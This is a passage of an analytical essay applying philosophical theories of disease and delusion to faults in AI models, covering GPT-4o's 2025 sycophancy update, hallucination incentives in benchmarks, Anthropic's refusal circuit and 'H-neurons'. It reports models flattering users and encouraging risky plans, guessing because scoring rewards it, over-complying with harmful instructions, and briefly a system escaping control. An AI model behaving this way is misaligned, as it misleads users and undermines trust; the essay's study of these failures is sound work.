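Wakefield's hybrid account is useful where people disagree about function but agree about harm. In 1973, the American Psychiatric Association stopped classifying homosexuality as a disorder. Robert Spitzer, who defended the decision, argued that homosexuality could be harmless whether or not it involved a malfunction. Wakefield's account allows this argument, but Boorse's biostatistical theory does not.

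Boorse (2024), in *Wakefield's Harm-Based Critique of the Biostatistical Theory*, replies that medicine recognises many harmless diseases. Emphysema, for instance, permanently enlarges small airspaces in the lungs and destroys their walls, but symptoms don't appear until it has disabled at least a third of the working lung tissue. Pathologists find some emphysema in as much as half the population, but in one American survey only 18 people in 1,000 said that a health professional had ever told them they had it. Boorse concludes that emphysema does no noticeable harm to most people who have it.

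One objection is that this makes everybody ill. Lennart Nordenfelt pointed out that on Boorse's theory a single dead cell makes a person less than healthy. Boorse accepts this, since he defines perfect health as the absence of any pathology and thinks nobody has it. Wakefield answers that a person can have a diseased part without having a disorder. But Boorse finds no sign of this distinction in medical usage, where a man with an inflamed prostate has prostatitis even if he never notices it. He also argues that the distinction between a diseased part and a disordered person doesn't match the one between harmless and harmful. If homosexuality were a malfunction, it would be a malfunction of the whole person, not of a part, yet Wakefield allows that it could be harmless.

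The fifth edition of the *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* also leaves some room for harmless disorders. Amoretti and Lalumera (2019) point out that it treats distress and disability as usual in a mental disorder, but not necessary.

Wakefield has also weakened his harm requirement. He once required significant harm, but according to a commentary on *Harm as a necessary component of the concept of medical disorder*, he now counts mildly harmful malfunctions as disorders. This makes his account less distinctive, because many of the malfunctions he wanted to exclude may be slightly harmful.

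Boorse and Wakefield disagree about which conditions count as a "disease" or "disorder", but they agree that a part can malfunction without harming anyone. So neither gives an engineer a reason to wait for harm before calling part of a model malfunctioning.

### Why a delusion is more than a false belief

In *Delusions as Harmful Malfunctioning Beliefs*, Miyazono asks what makes a belief pathological rather than merely mistaken or irrational. A woman who thinks that Istanbul is the capital of Turkey has probably just made a mistake. A man who believes, without good evidence, that he is cleverer than his colleagues may be irrational but healthy. But a patient who believes that "The Organization" has painted the doors in a street to send him a message has a pathological belief.

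Extreme irrationality is an obvious answer, but some delusions may be reasonable responses to very odd evidence. Max Coltheart, Peter Menzies and John Sutton argue this about the impostor belief in the Capgras delusion. Their argument uses Bayes' theorem, which can be written as

P(I | O) / P(S | O) = [P(I) / P(S)] × [P(O | I) / P(O | S)].

Here, I is the hypothesis that the woman in front of the patient is an impostor, S is the hypothesis that she is his wife, and O is the missing feeling of familiarity. The first ratio on the right compares how probable the two hypotheses were beforehand. The second compares how probable the missing feeling is under each. Suppose he starts out thinking an impostor is 10,000 times less probable than his wife, but thinks the missing feeling is 100,000 times more probable if she is an impostor. The impostor hypothesis is then ten times as probable as the alternative,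 so it is rational for him to believe it.

Ryan McKay objects that an exact double taking a wife's place would be close to a miracle. If we make an impostor a billion times less probable beforehand, the impostor hypothesis is still 10,000 times less probable than the alternative after the same evidence. McKay thinks people with the delusion give too little weight to this initial improbability. Miyazono replies that healthy people also neglect initial probabilities, so this kind of irrationality doesn't distinguish delusions from ordinary beliefs.

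Miyazono also rejects the view that strange content makes a belief pathological. Some delusions have quite ordinary content, such as that a husband is having an affair, and physicists hold some very strange beliefs. He follows Wakefield in holding that a delusion is pathological because it significantly harms wellbeing and involves psychological mechanisms that fail to do what evolution selected them for. *Delusions and Beliefs*, Metapsychology's review of the book in which he develops this account, reports that he agrees with Lisa Bortolotti that delusions are continuous with other beliefs in how rational they are.

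Bortolotti (2022) explains in *Are delusions pathological beliefs?* that Miyazono broadens both of Wakefield's requirements. He counts harm to the person's family and friends, so a delusion that makes someone happy can still be pathological if it disrupts life at home. He also allows the malfunction to be indirect. The mechanisms that form and maintain beliefs may work properly, as long as some other malfunctioning mechanism contributed to the belief. In the Capgras delusion, the problem with recognising faces would be enough.

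### Objections to Miyazono

Allowing indirect malfunctions seems to make too many beliefs pathological. Bortolotti asks how we could ever rule out that some faulty mechanism contributed to a belief. Suppose a man with poor eyesight misreads a bus timetable and waits an hour in the rain. A defective lens contributed to a false belief that was bad for him, but we would send him to an optician rather than a psychiatrist. Bortolotti argues that a belief is pathological only if the malfunction affects how the person forms or maintains beliefs, and that otherwise the experience is pathological.

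Whether delusions meet this stricter requirement depends on what produces them besides the strange experience. On Coltheart's account, the person has lost the ability to reject a belief despite strong evidence against it, and this loss is a malfunction. On McKay's account, the person has a bias towards hypotheses that explain the experience well, even if they are improbable. Lancellotta and Bortolotti argue that such a bias needn't be a malfunction because it can be helpful in other circumstances. Bortolotti gives the example of a scientist who abandons a well-accepted theory to explain some awkward new data. She also doubts Coltheart's evidence, since people without delusions often resist evidence against beliefs that matter to them. Sullivan-Bissett (2022) likewise treats delusions as misfunctions, not malfunctions.

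Another objection is that the belief may be a defence against something worse. McKay and the philosopher Daniel Dennett compare some false beliefs to the breaking of a shear pin, which is designed to snap under too heavy a load to protect the rest of the machine. One man who had recently become disabled falsely believed that his former partner still loved him and had married him. The belief may have protected him from depression or suicide, and he gradually gave it up. If our minds evolved to let wishes influence beliefs in such a crisis, then the mechanism that produced his belief was performing its function.

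Bortolotti reports that Miyazono finds the case for delusions being biologically adaptive weak. She agrees but argues that some delusions are still psychologically helpful. If functions come from natural selection, his reply is good enough for the malfunction requirement. A belief can comfort someone without that being its function, just as a nose can hold up glasses. But the comfort still counts against the claim that the belief is harmful.

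Even when someone with a delusion is suffering, the delusion may not be the cause. Bortolotti says the delusion may be a poor response to a trauma that was already causing the suffering, or other people may cause the harm by avoiding the person after hearing about the belief. She also describes the "insight paradox", in which people who come to recognise their beliefs as delusions sometimes become severely depressed. Some delusions do cause direct harm, as when a delusion of guilt leads someone to injure themselves, so we have to judge the harm case by case.

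Bortolotti also objects to counting harm to family and friends. Miyazono compares a delusion to a malfunctioning heart, but heart failure is a disease because of what it does to the patient, not because it upsets the patient's family. Bortolotti ultimately doubts that a single belief can be pathological at all, because the same belief may help one person manage their life and prevent another from doing so. She would rather ask whether the whole person can still act effectively.

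It is also doubtful that a harmful malfunction is enough to make a belief pathological. On some theories of meaning, every false belief involves a failure of function, but a harmful false belief may be an ordinary mistake. Miyazono considers this objection and thinks his account survives it. But Sakakibara (2022), in *On the nature, pathology, and etiology of delusions*, holds that a harmful malfunction is necessary but not sufficient.

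Miyazono could reply that a failure of function isn't always a malfunction. The reader who trusts a misprinted encyclopedia has a false belief, but her mechanisms are working properly. But this reply doesn't cover every case. A man might miscount his tablets and take too many. If Sullivan-Bissett is right that miscounting is an everyday malfunction, his mistake is a harmful malfunction, yet he doesn't have a disorder. Miyazono would have to deny that miscounting is a malfunction or add a requirement to his account.

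### Four combinations in models

We can sort faults in AI models by the same two questions, whether some part is malfunctioning and whether the result harms anyone.

| | Harmful | Not harmful |
|---|---|---|
| **Malfunctioning** | A faulty update damages the weights that recall drug doses, and a patient gets ten times the right dose | A damaged model gives Paris as the capital of every country, but its user asks only about France |
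| **Not malfunctioning** | Training rewards a chatbot for answers that users like, and it praises a user's dangerous plan | A feature responds correctly to a script that almost nobody writes |

Only the malfunction behind the wrong dose could count as a disorder on Wakefield's account, and only if we changed his definition, which requires a disorder to harm whoever has it. In medicine, the harm falls mainly on the person with the malfunction. Here it falls on the patient, and the model isn't harmed unless it has welfare of its own. Without the change, a model that lacks welfare could never have a disorder, however badly it malfunctioned.

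Miyazono's inclusion of family and friends partly solves this problem, but the people a model harms may have no relationship with it. The victim of a fraudulent letter may never learn that a model translated it. We would have to count harm to anyone, as people already do with ordinary tools. Failing brakes count as harmful because they endanger the driver and pedestrians, regardless of whether they are bad for the car.

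If harm to others were enough for a mental disorder, psychiatrists could end up diagnosing people for being immoral. *Should Behavior Harmful to Others Be a Sufficient Criterion of Mental Disorders?* discusses antisocial personality disorder, where the behaviour that leads to a diagnosis often harms other people. Nobody has shown that a model can suffer from an unfair diagnosis as a person can, but a misleading diagnosis can still lead its engineers to look for the wrong fault. The model that translates the swindler's letter harms the victim, but an engineer who looked for a broken translation feature because of that harm would not find one.

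Harm to other people also depends on facts outside the network. Suppose two hospitals run copies of the model with the damaged dose weights. At one, a pharmacist catches the error. At the other, nobody checks the prescriptions, and a patient dies. Both copies have the same defect, so it would be odd to say that only the second is malfunctioning. The harm is a reason to switch off both copies immediately, but engineers can diagnose the defect from either one.

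Deployment functions make it a little harder to separate malfunction from harm, because a part that fails to perform one will usually disappoint somebody. Fagerberg, in *Medical Disorder Is Not a Black Box Essentialist Concept*, reports De Block and Sholl's related worry that harm and malfunction don't separate neatly in medicine. But disappointing someone isn't the same as harming them. When a swindler's chatbot breaks and stops writing fraudulent letters, the swindler is disappointed, but everyone else is better off.

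Bortolotti's worry about indirect malfunctions also applies here. If a broken thermometer sends a chatbot a reading of 20 °C, and the chatbot reports that the room is at 20 °C, a malfunction contributed to its answer. But the malfunction is in the thermometer, and repairing the chatbot wouldn't help. Engineers therefore have to locate the malfunction, and a state isn't defective just because it is indirectly connected to a wrong answer.

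### The flattering version of GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. The updated model praised users' ideas too readily, and OpenAI acknowledged that it also encouraged their anger, doubts and impulsive decisions. The company said this behaviour could endanger people's mental health and lead them to depend emotionally on the chatbot or take risks. Three days after the update, OpenAI began restoring the previous version.

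OpenAI described the cause in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) and *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). It trained the model by reinforcement learning, using several reward signals, which are scores for different qualities of an answer. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so the new signal probably made the problem worse. In some cases, the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations also contributed.

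An invented example shows how a useful signal can have this effect. Suppose a user asks whether to spend all her savings on a weak business idea. A candid answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on predicted thumbs-up, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If training uses only the main signal, the candid answer gets the higher reward. If the main signal has 60% of the weight and the thumbs-up signal 40%, the rewards are

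candid: 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.64

flattering: 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.72.

Training starts to favour flattery once the thumbs-up signal has more than about 29% of the weight, even if every calculation in the training process is correct.

If this is roughly what happened, the parts of GPT-4o that produced the flattery were doing what the latest training had rewarded. On an etiological account that looks at recent selection, they were performing their function. The system as a whole was failing at its deployment function, because OpenAI had wanted a chatbot that gave honest and useful advice, but this doesn't show that a part had broken. The flattery could have been the normal result of the new rewards, in which case another training run with the same rewards would probably have produced it too. OpenAI's account supports this explanation but doesn't prove it, because the company called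 its assessment early and didn't publish repeated runs.

OpenAI first changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before a ChatGPT conversation. It then restored the older version of the model, which took about a day. Restoring the old weights would remove the flattery whether damage or the new rewards caused it, so the success of the restoration doesn't help us choose between the two explanations.

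OpenAI's later changes concerned how it tests and releases models. Before it released the update, its automated evaluations looked good and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release specifically measured sycophancy, and it released the update anyway. It promised to add such tests and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when other measurements were good. It also planned to let some users try new versions early and give feedback. These are sensible remedies for a badly chosen reward. If a storage fault had damaged the weights, OpenAI would have needed to find the fault, and it could have kept the rewards as they were.

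### "Malfunction" in official documents

Policymakers use "malfunction" more broadly than philosophers do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, divides the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. The category "risks from malfunctions" covers "reliability challenges", such as invented information and faulty code, and "loss of control", in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control.

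Unlike malicious use, the category covers harms that nobody used the system to cause, so of the four faults it mainly concerns harmfulness. It includes false answers that could mislead someone. It also includes defective parts, but a model can qualify without one. The sycophantic GPT-4o would fit even if every part of it was doing what training had rewarded, and so would a system that escaped control by competently pursuing a goal it had learned in training. An unusual state that posed no danger would not fit the category.

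This is a reasonable way to organise a report on risk, because readers want to know what could hurt people and whether that requires an attacker. It could mislead an engineer who assumed that every listed risk came from a broken component.

The European Union's AI Act defines a serious incident as "an incident or malfunctioning of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to" death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of legal obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

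Of the four faults, the definition requires only harm, if we count breaches of fundamental rights as harms. A malfunction can cause the harm, but the word "incident" also covers other causes. If a sycophantic chatbot encouraged a user to stop taking essential medicine and he died, its developer couldn't exclude the case from the definition just by showing that no part of the model was defective. A false answer or a statistically abnormal state counts only if it leads to one of the listed outcomes.

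A malfunction that has not yet hurt anyone falls outside the definition of a serious incident. The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the law also covered incidents that might have led to serious harm or might still do so, but the final text does not. The damaged dose weights are therefore not a serious incident at the hospital where the pharmacist catches every error, but the same weights are one at the other hospital, where they caused a death.

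## Are hallucinations malfunctions?

In a small test in May 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked three chatbots for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation (*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, 2025). ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, answered "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning" and gave the year as 2002. The real title is "Probabilistic and on-line methods in machine learning", and the year was 2001. Models from DeepSeek and Meta gave other false titles and got the year and university wrong. None of the three chatbots searched the web.

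A hallucination is a fluent false answer that a model presents as true. This includes the confident errors that Xu and colleagues call delusions, but not gibberish, fiction that a user asked for, or the reply "I don't know". *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) distinguishes intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the text the user supplied, from extrinsic ones, which contradict the training data or the outside world. The false dissertation titles are extrinsic hallucinations. DeepSeek-V3's answers were intrinsic hallucinations when it counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK" in all ten trials.

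Every hallucination is therefore false, but the definition implies nothing about harm, rarity or defects.

### Dysfunction or strategy?

The philosopher Justin Garson, who bases function on differential retention, has written a book contrasting two ways of understanding madness. *Reconceptualizing Delusion* (Palafox-Harris and Sullivan Bissett, 2025) applies his contrast to delusions. On the dysfunction approach, a person is mad because something in their mind or brain isn't working as it should. On the strategy approach, madness is "a machine operating as it ought". For example, a delusion might help someone make sense of a very strange experience.

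Palafox-Harris and Sullivan-Bissett think that delusions may be strategies, but that something may still have gone wrong. A strategy can be a response to a dysfunction somewhere else, as when someone limps to protect an injured ankle. It can also be a bad strategy, since a person with a strange experience would do better to conclude that they are ill. And a strategy may rely on everyday errors of reasoning, so it needn't come from mechanisms performing their evolved functions well. They conclude that the distinction between everyday and abnormal dysfunction matters more than the one between dysfunction and strategy.

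On the strategy reading, a language model hallucinates because training usually rewarded its disposition to give plausible answers even when it lacked the information. This doesn't require the model to intend anything. On the dysfunction reading, some part of the model should have prevented the false answer but failed to.

A third possibility is that hallucinations are a by-product. *What Large Language Models Know* (2024) argues that they result from the design of these systems and are not accidental glitches. But this doesn't show that they are a strategy, because something can lack a function without being a glitch, as the heart's thumping does.

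### When a guess pays

Kalai and colleagues compare language models to students who bluff in exams. Let p be the probability that a guess is right, and let c be the number of points that a wrong answer costs. If a right answer earns one point and "I don't know" earns none, the average score for guessing is

p − (1 − p)c.

If a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer loses none, a model that is 20% confident in its answer averages 0.2 points by guessing, which beats the 0 for "I don't know". If a wrong answer loses 3 points, guessing averages 0.2 − 0.8 × 3 = −2.2, and the model should decline to answer.

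When wrong answers aren't penalized, a model scores better on average by guessing than by declining to answer, even if the guess is unlikely to be right. A random guess at someone's birthday, for example, has a 1 in 365 chance of being right. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January in three attempts, all wrong.

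"Why Language Models Hallucinate" reviews ten popular benchmarks and finds that nine grade answers as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gives partial credit, but may still score an honest refusal below a fluent answer with invented details. Suppose two models take a 1,000-question test, and each knows 600 of the answers. The first declines the other 400 questions, while the second guesses, getting 80 right and 320 wrong. Right-or-wrong grading gives the first model 600 points and the second 680. If each wrong answer cost 3 points, the first would still score 600, but the second would score 680 − 960 = −280.

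To change the incentive, the paper proposes that benchmark instructions include a confidence target, t, and that a wrong answer lose t/(1 − t) points. Guessing then raises the expected score only if p, the probability that the answer is correct, is greater than t. The penalty is 3 points for a target of 75% (the paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3) and 9 points for a target of 90%.

This gives the strategy reading some support. A benchmark run after training doesn't change a model's weights, but developers tend to keep the versions that score well, which is differential retention in Garson's sense. Reinforcement learning can also reward guesses directly. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that human raters often prefer confident answers to hedged ones, so a reward model trained on their ratings may score a plausible made-up answer above an admission that the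 model doesn't know. User feedback can produce sycophancy in a similar way.

If training did reward guessing, then the disposition to guess has an etiological function, which is to earn points. That remains its function even though most guesses made at 20% confidence fail, just as the function of sperm is to fertilize an egg even though most never reach one. The evidence that training rewarded guessing is indirect, though. Kalai and colleagues show that guessing is the best policy under common scoring rules, but they don't measure how many hallucinations those rules caused in any model. They also cite evidence that training on human feedback reduces some hallucinations, such as conspiracy theories and common misconceptions.

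### Errors without false data

Pretraining can produce errors before anyone rewards the model for guessing. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model that fits its training text well will usually generate some falsehoods, even if the text contains none. Their proof connects generating statements with judging whether statements are true.

Let V be the set of valid statements and E the set of plausible false ones. The judging test mixes the two equally. Half of its items are valid statements, drawn as they occur in the training text, and half are random falsehoods. A language model can take this test if we count it as accepting any statement to which it gives a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible falsehoods. If it misjudges a share m of the items, then the probability that it generates a falsehood is at least

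2m − |V|/|E| − δ.

The model can fail the test in two ways, and both lead it to generate falsehoods. If it accepts a false statement, it gives that statement a probability above 1/|E|, so it will sometimes generate the statement. If it rejects a valid statement, it gives that statement too little probability. In a calibrated model, the missing probability goes to other statements that the model gives low probability, nearly all of which are false. The factor of 2 appears because each kind of statement makes up only half of the test.

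The term δ measures how badly calibrated the model is. It is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the statements it accepts and their total probability in the training text. Pretraining tends to make δ small. If the model gave these statements too much probability overall, scaling their probabilities down slightly would lower the loss, and gradient descent would tend to do so.

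When a model is asked for someone's birthday, there are 364 wrong dates and two valid replies, the right date and "I don't know", so |V|/|E| is about 0.5%. A calibrated model that misjudges 15% of the test items will therefore give a false date at least 29.5% of the time.

A birthday is also hard to work out from other facts, so a model has to learn it from text that mentions it. The paper shows that, for facts like this, the error rate after pretraining is at least roughly the share of facts that appear only once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear once, we should expect false answers for at least about 20% of them. The exact theorem subtracts some corrections, which for birthdays and 100 million training examples lower the minimum by about two percentage points, to about 18%. The reasoning comes from Alan Turing's method for estimating what a sample has missed. If a biologist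 nets many species only once, the lake probably holds many others she hasn't caught.

Some errors have other causes. An old-fashioned model might predict each word from only the previous two, so after "completely out of" it can't use the earlier pronoun that determines whether "her mind" or "his mind" is correct. If the two are equally common, it will be wrong at least half the time. DeepSeek-V3's trouble with counting letters may be a limit of this kind, since it receives "DEEPSEEK" as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K.

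This part of the argument supports the by-product reading better than the strategy reading. A model with no information about someone's birthday can be perfectly calibrated if it gives each date a probability of 1/365, but sampling from those probabilities will nearly always produce a wrong date. Pretraining kept the model's tendency to write a plausible date because that tendency lowered the loss on other people's birthdays, and the false date for this person did nothing to lower it.

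### Are hallucinations inevitable?

Kalai and colleagues say that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models, which have only been pretrained. A program that used a fixed database of answers and a calculator, and otherwise replied "I don't know", would never hallucinate, but it would be a poor model of ordinary text.

*Hallucination is Inevitable*, a 2024 paper by Xu and others (not the team that studied delusions), makes a stronger claim. As Cossio explains, it treats a language model as a computable function from questions to answers and proves that, for any such model, there is some ground truth that the model gets wrong on infinitely many questions.

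The proof uses a diagonal argument. It lists all the models as h₁, h₂, h₃ and so on, and all the possible questions as s₁, s₂, s₃ and so on. It then defines the true answers so that the answer to s₁ differs from the one h₁ gives, the answer to s₂ differs from those of h₁ and h₂, and so on. An answer is always available because it has to differ from only finitely many others. Every model is therefore wrong about all questions from some point on. For example, h₅ is wrong about s₅ and every later question.

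*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) concludes that, if this result is correct, developers should aim to manage and disclose hallucinations, because they can't eliminate them. But the proof uses a truth constructed specifically to make the models fail, and it doesn't show that the facts of medicine or history would also make them fail. A model could also be wrong on infinitely many questions and still rarely give a wrong answer. If users ask the nth question with probability 1/2ⁿ, the infinitely many questions after the twentieth together come up less than once in a million times.

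Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, use this point to reconcile the theorem with a more hopeful one. They prove that the probability of hallucination can be made as small as we like, given a suitable learning method, enough good data, and some knowledge of how long the inputs tend to be. They conclude that when hallucinations are a practical problem, the data or the algorithm is the cause. Their result doesn't assume that the truth follows any pattern, so the data would presumably have to cover almost every question users are likely to ask. Real training data are far from that, as the single-mention birthdays show.

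The disagreement with Kalai and colleagues is partly about the definition of "hallucination". The 2024 paper assumes that each question has exactly one correct output and counts any other output as a hallucination. By that definition, a model that always replied "I don't know" would hallucinate constantly, even though it never gave a false answer.

Even if some hallucinations are inevitable, they could still be malfunctions, just as a failing heart is malfunctioning even though every heart eventually fails.

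### The familiar-name circuit

The best evidence for a dysfunction reading comes from Anthropic's study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of its smaller models. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a circuit that controls whether the model answers a question or declines. It works roughly as follows:

1. One part of the circuit is active by default, and causes the model to reply that it doesn't have enough information.
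2. If the question names someone familiar, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, features for known entities become active.
3. These features inhibit the default refusal, and the model answers.
4. If the name is unfamiliar, such as "Michael Batkin", the features stay inactive and the model declines.

The researchers tested this by activating the "known answer" features during the question about Michael Batkin, and the model then said fairly consistently that he plays chess. Inhibiting the features for unknown names or for being unable to answer had the same effect. So the model can invent a fluent answer when something prevents it from refusing.

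The same failure sometimes happens without any intervention. When the model recognises a name but has no other information about the person, the familiarity features can switch off the refusal, and the model makes up an answer. Anthropic calls this a misfire.

Whether the features are defective, as that word suggests, depends on what they represent. Anthropic uses two labels for them, "known entities" and "known answer". If the features represent that a name is familiar, they are correct in these cases, and the fault is in later parts of the model, which treat familiarity as a sign that the answer is available. If they represent that the answer is available, they are false. This is the disjunction problem again, and the Michael Batkin intervention doesn't solve it, because activating the features would remove the refusal under either description.

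The circuit may also reflect a reasonable trade-off. Suppose a model is asked 1,000 questions about familiar names and has the answers to 900. With a loose setting, it answers all of them and gets 900 right and 100 wrong. With a strict setting, it gets 600 right and 20 wrong. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer carries no penalty, the loose setting scores 900 and the strict one 600. The strict setting does better only if a wrong answer loses more than 3.75 points. A misfire could therefore be a side effect of a setting that improved the model's overall score in training, just as a prey animal's false alarms can be a side effect of caution that helps it survive. The same circuit would then be evidence for the strategy reading.

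A defect, such as a faulty update that weakened the default refusal, would make the model start inventing facts about Michael Batkin too, and comparing the model with an earlier checkpoint would reveal what had changed. Anthropic doesn't report such damage. In its account, the weights are as training left them, and the failure occurs when the model recognizes a name but lacks the information requested. If familiarity and information nearly always went together during training, this condition is abNormal and the failure is a misfunction. If training included many half-familiar names, the circuit has probably reached a limit of its design.

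The history of the circuit may have two stages. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, 2026) cites Ferrando and colleagues, who found directions related to knowledge of entities and reported that mechanisms from base models also affect chat models' behaviour. Pretraining may have kept such features because they helped predict text about famous people, and later training may then have used them to control refusals. On the view that recent selection determines function, a misfire is a failure only relative to their use in controlling refusals.

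Anthropic says its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short, simple prompts, and that some of what the method shows may be an artefact of the tools. Anthropic also says a person needs a few hours to understand the circuits for a prompt of a few dozen words, so nobody could trace a large sample of hallucinations this way.

### Is the right answer inside?

When a model gives a false answer, the network may lack the correct one, or it may contain the correct one but fail to output it. In the first case, the fact has to come from new training or a search, or else the model should decline to answer. In the second, the fault to fix lies somewhere between the internal state that carries the fact and the output.

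With the compiler bug in Anthropic's serving system, for example, the right answer was there and only the choice of tokens went wrong.

A model can also give the right answer and then change it when the user expresses doubt. One standard test of sycophancy checks for this. The information must have been available to the model, since it had just used it.

Letter counting is a less clear case. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, spells "DEEPSEEK" letter by letter and correctly finds one D. Kalai and colleagues infer that, if R1 and DeepSeek-V3 had similar training data, R1 is the better model for this task. But R1's success shows that a model can reach information about spelling in several steps. V3 may contain the same information in a form it can't use in a single step.

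Many models carry a signal that an answer is likely to be wrong. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* cites a finding by Kadavath and colleagues that larger models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. But a model can have this signal without having the right answer. For example, its internal state might mark 15 June as a guess at someone's birthday without containing the real date.

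To look for hidden answers, a researcher could take 200 questions that a model gets wrong and show it four possible answers to each. A probe then uses the model's activations to pick an answer to each question, without having been trained on that question. Guessing would get about 50 right. If the probe gets 130 right, and we assume that it guesses whenever the information is missing, the model has usable information about roughly 107 of the questions, since 107 plus a quarter of the other 93 is about 130.

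Even if the model's internal states separate the four candidates, those states may not exist when the model has only the question, because recognising a title in a list is easier than recalling it. Researchers would need an intervention to show that the states could have produced the right reply.

### Hallucination-associated neurons

Another way to locate the fault is to look for neurons that are especially active during false answers. *H-Neurons* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) did this in six open models from the Mistral, Gemma and Llama families, with 4 to 70 billion parameters.

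They asked each model general-knowledge questions ten times and kept only those it always got right or always got wrong, until they had 1,000 of each. GPT-4o then marked the words in each reply that contained the actual answer. For those words, they measured how much each neuron j contributed to the output of its layer:

contribution of j = ‖h⁽ʲ⁾‖ / ‖h‖.

Here h is the output of the part of the layer that contains the neuron, h⁽ʲ⁾ is the part of h that comes from neuron j alone, and the double bars stand for length. Finally, they trained a classifier to detect false answers from these contributions, with a penalty that pushed most of its weights to zero. They called the neurons with positive weights H-neurons, which made up at most 0.035% of the neurons in any model tested.

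A classifier based on H-neurons detected false answers much better than one based on the same number of random neurons. In Gemma-3-27B, it correctly classified 83.6% of replies to general-knowledge questions, against 65.2% for the random-neuron classifier. On questions about things that don't exist, such as a medicine with an invented name, the figures were 95.9% and 58.2%. The paper says that H-neurons did better in every model and setting, but in its results for Llama-3.1-8B on invented things, the H-neuron classifier scored 43.1% and the random-neuron classifier 50.6%.

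Gao and colleagues then multiplied the activity of these neurons by factors from 0 to 3. Higher activity generally made the models more likely to accept false premises, follow misleading text, give in when a user expressed doubt and obey harmful instructions. The researchers conclude that the neurons promote "over-compliance", a tendency to satisfy a request even when the response is false or unsafe. The trend wasn't always smooth, and they suggest that strong amplification may have pushed some internal states outside their normal range.

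The classifiers still detected false answers well above chance when applied to the base models, and later training had changed the H-neurons less than most others. The neurons therefore seem to come from pretraining. Over-compliance is then a doubtful description of their original function, because a base model continues text and has no user to comply with. Pretraining may have kept the neurons because they helped produce fluent continuations, and the chat model may have come to use them for answering requests.

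If these neurons promote an answer whether or not the information is available, they resemble a strategy or a by-product more than a broken part. Gao and colleagues also say that suppressing them isn't enough to control hallucination while keeping the model useful.

In September 2026, Cavus and colleagues published a partial replication on Gemma 3 4B and MedGemma 4B, a medical version of it. Their classifiers again detected false answers, with an AUROC for Gemma of 0.81 on general knowledge and 0.97 on biomedical questions, but only 0.63 on a set of questions from the web. They say some of their results exceed the original ones, but they compare an AUROC's distance from chance with the earlier paper's gain in accuracy over random neurons, which are different measures.

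The replication casts more doubt on the claim that these particular neurons are special. In Gemma, 19 of the 22 H-neurons correlated above 0.7 with at least one neuron that the classifier had left out. A classifier penalised for using many neurons will pick one from a correlated group more or less arbitrarily. Resampling the training data changed the selection substantially, and no neuron was selected for all three sets of questions.

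In their experiment, switching off nine H-neurons in Gemma lowered its accuracy from 49.6% to 47.2%, while switching off random neurons from the same layers lowered it to 48.2%. If the H-neurons only caused falsehoods, we would expect accuracy to stay the same or rise. But the scoring counted every refusal as a wrong answer, so some of the lost accuracy may come from questions the model had guessed correctly before and now declined to answer. That would fit the original paper's account, but the accuracy figures don't separate refusals from false answers. The researchers also didn't test whether switching off the neurons damaged the model's other abilities.

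Both papers used models from 2025 or earlier, and the replication covered only one small Gemma model and its medical version. Researchers don't yet know whether the strongest models of late 2026 contain similar neurons.

### One false answer, five verdicts

The criteria give different results for GPT-4o's false dissertation title:

| Criterion | Verdict on the answer |
|---|---|
| Training history | Probably no malfunction, if training rewarded plausible text or guesses |
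| Deployment function | The system failed, but nobody has identified a faulty part |
| Normal conditions | Probably a misfunction, if the function was to give true answers |
| Statistical abnormality | Typical of chatbots asked this question |
| Harm | None known |

Training history and deployment function give different results because they set different goals. Pretraining favoured titles that looked right, and later scoring may have favoured guessing over admitting ignorance, but ChatGPT's users want the real title. The results would differ less if OpenAI's raters had checked facts like this one and marked down invented answers. By Coelho Mollo and Millière's argument, the model would then have a function of producing true statements, and the answer would be a failure on both accounts.

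To judge whether conditions were Normal, we must already assume such a function. If the function was only to produce a plausible title, GPT-4o succeeded and there is no failure to explain. If it was to give the true title, we have to ask what recall normally depends on. Kalai and colleagues note that large models seldom make mistakes about facts that many texts repeat, such as the title of Einstein's dissertation. The title of Kalai's dissertation probably appears in far fewer texts, so GPT-4o may have failed because this repetition, a condition of its past successes, was missing. Kalai's name appears on many papers, so it may also have been familiar enough to switch off a refusal. This is conjecture, because Anthropic found the circuit that does this in Claude, not in GPT-4o.

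Judging malfunction by statistical abnormality can conflict with judging it by deployment function, because a typical answer can still be useless. All three chatbots invented a title, so GPT-4o's answer wasn't unusual for the group, but it would look unusual next to GPT-4o's own answers about famous dissertations. As in Boorse's theory, whether the answer counts as abnormal depends on the comparison group.

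Unlike the other criteria, harm depends on who receives the answer, as with the two hospitals. Kalai helped run the test, so the false title was unlikely to mislead anyone, but a librarian who trusted it might have spent a day looking for a dissertation that doesn't exist.

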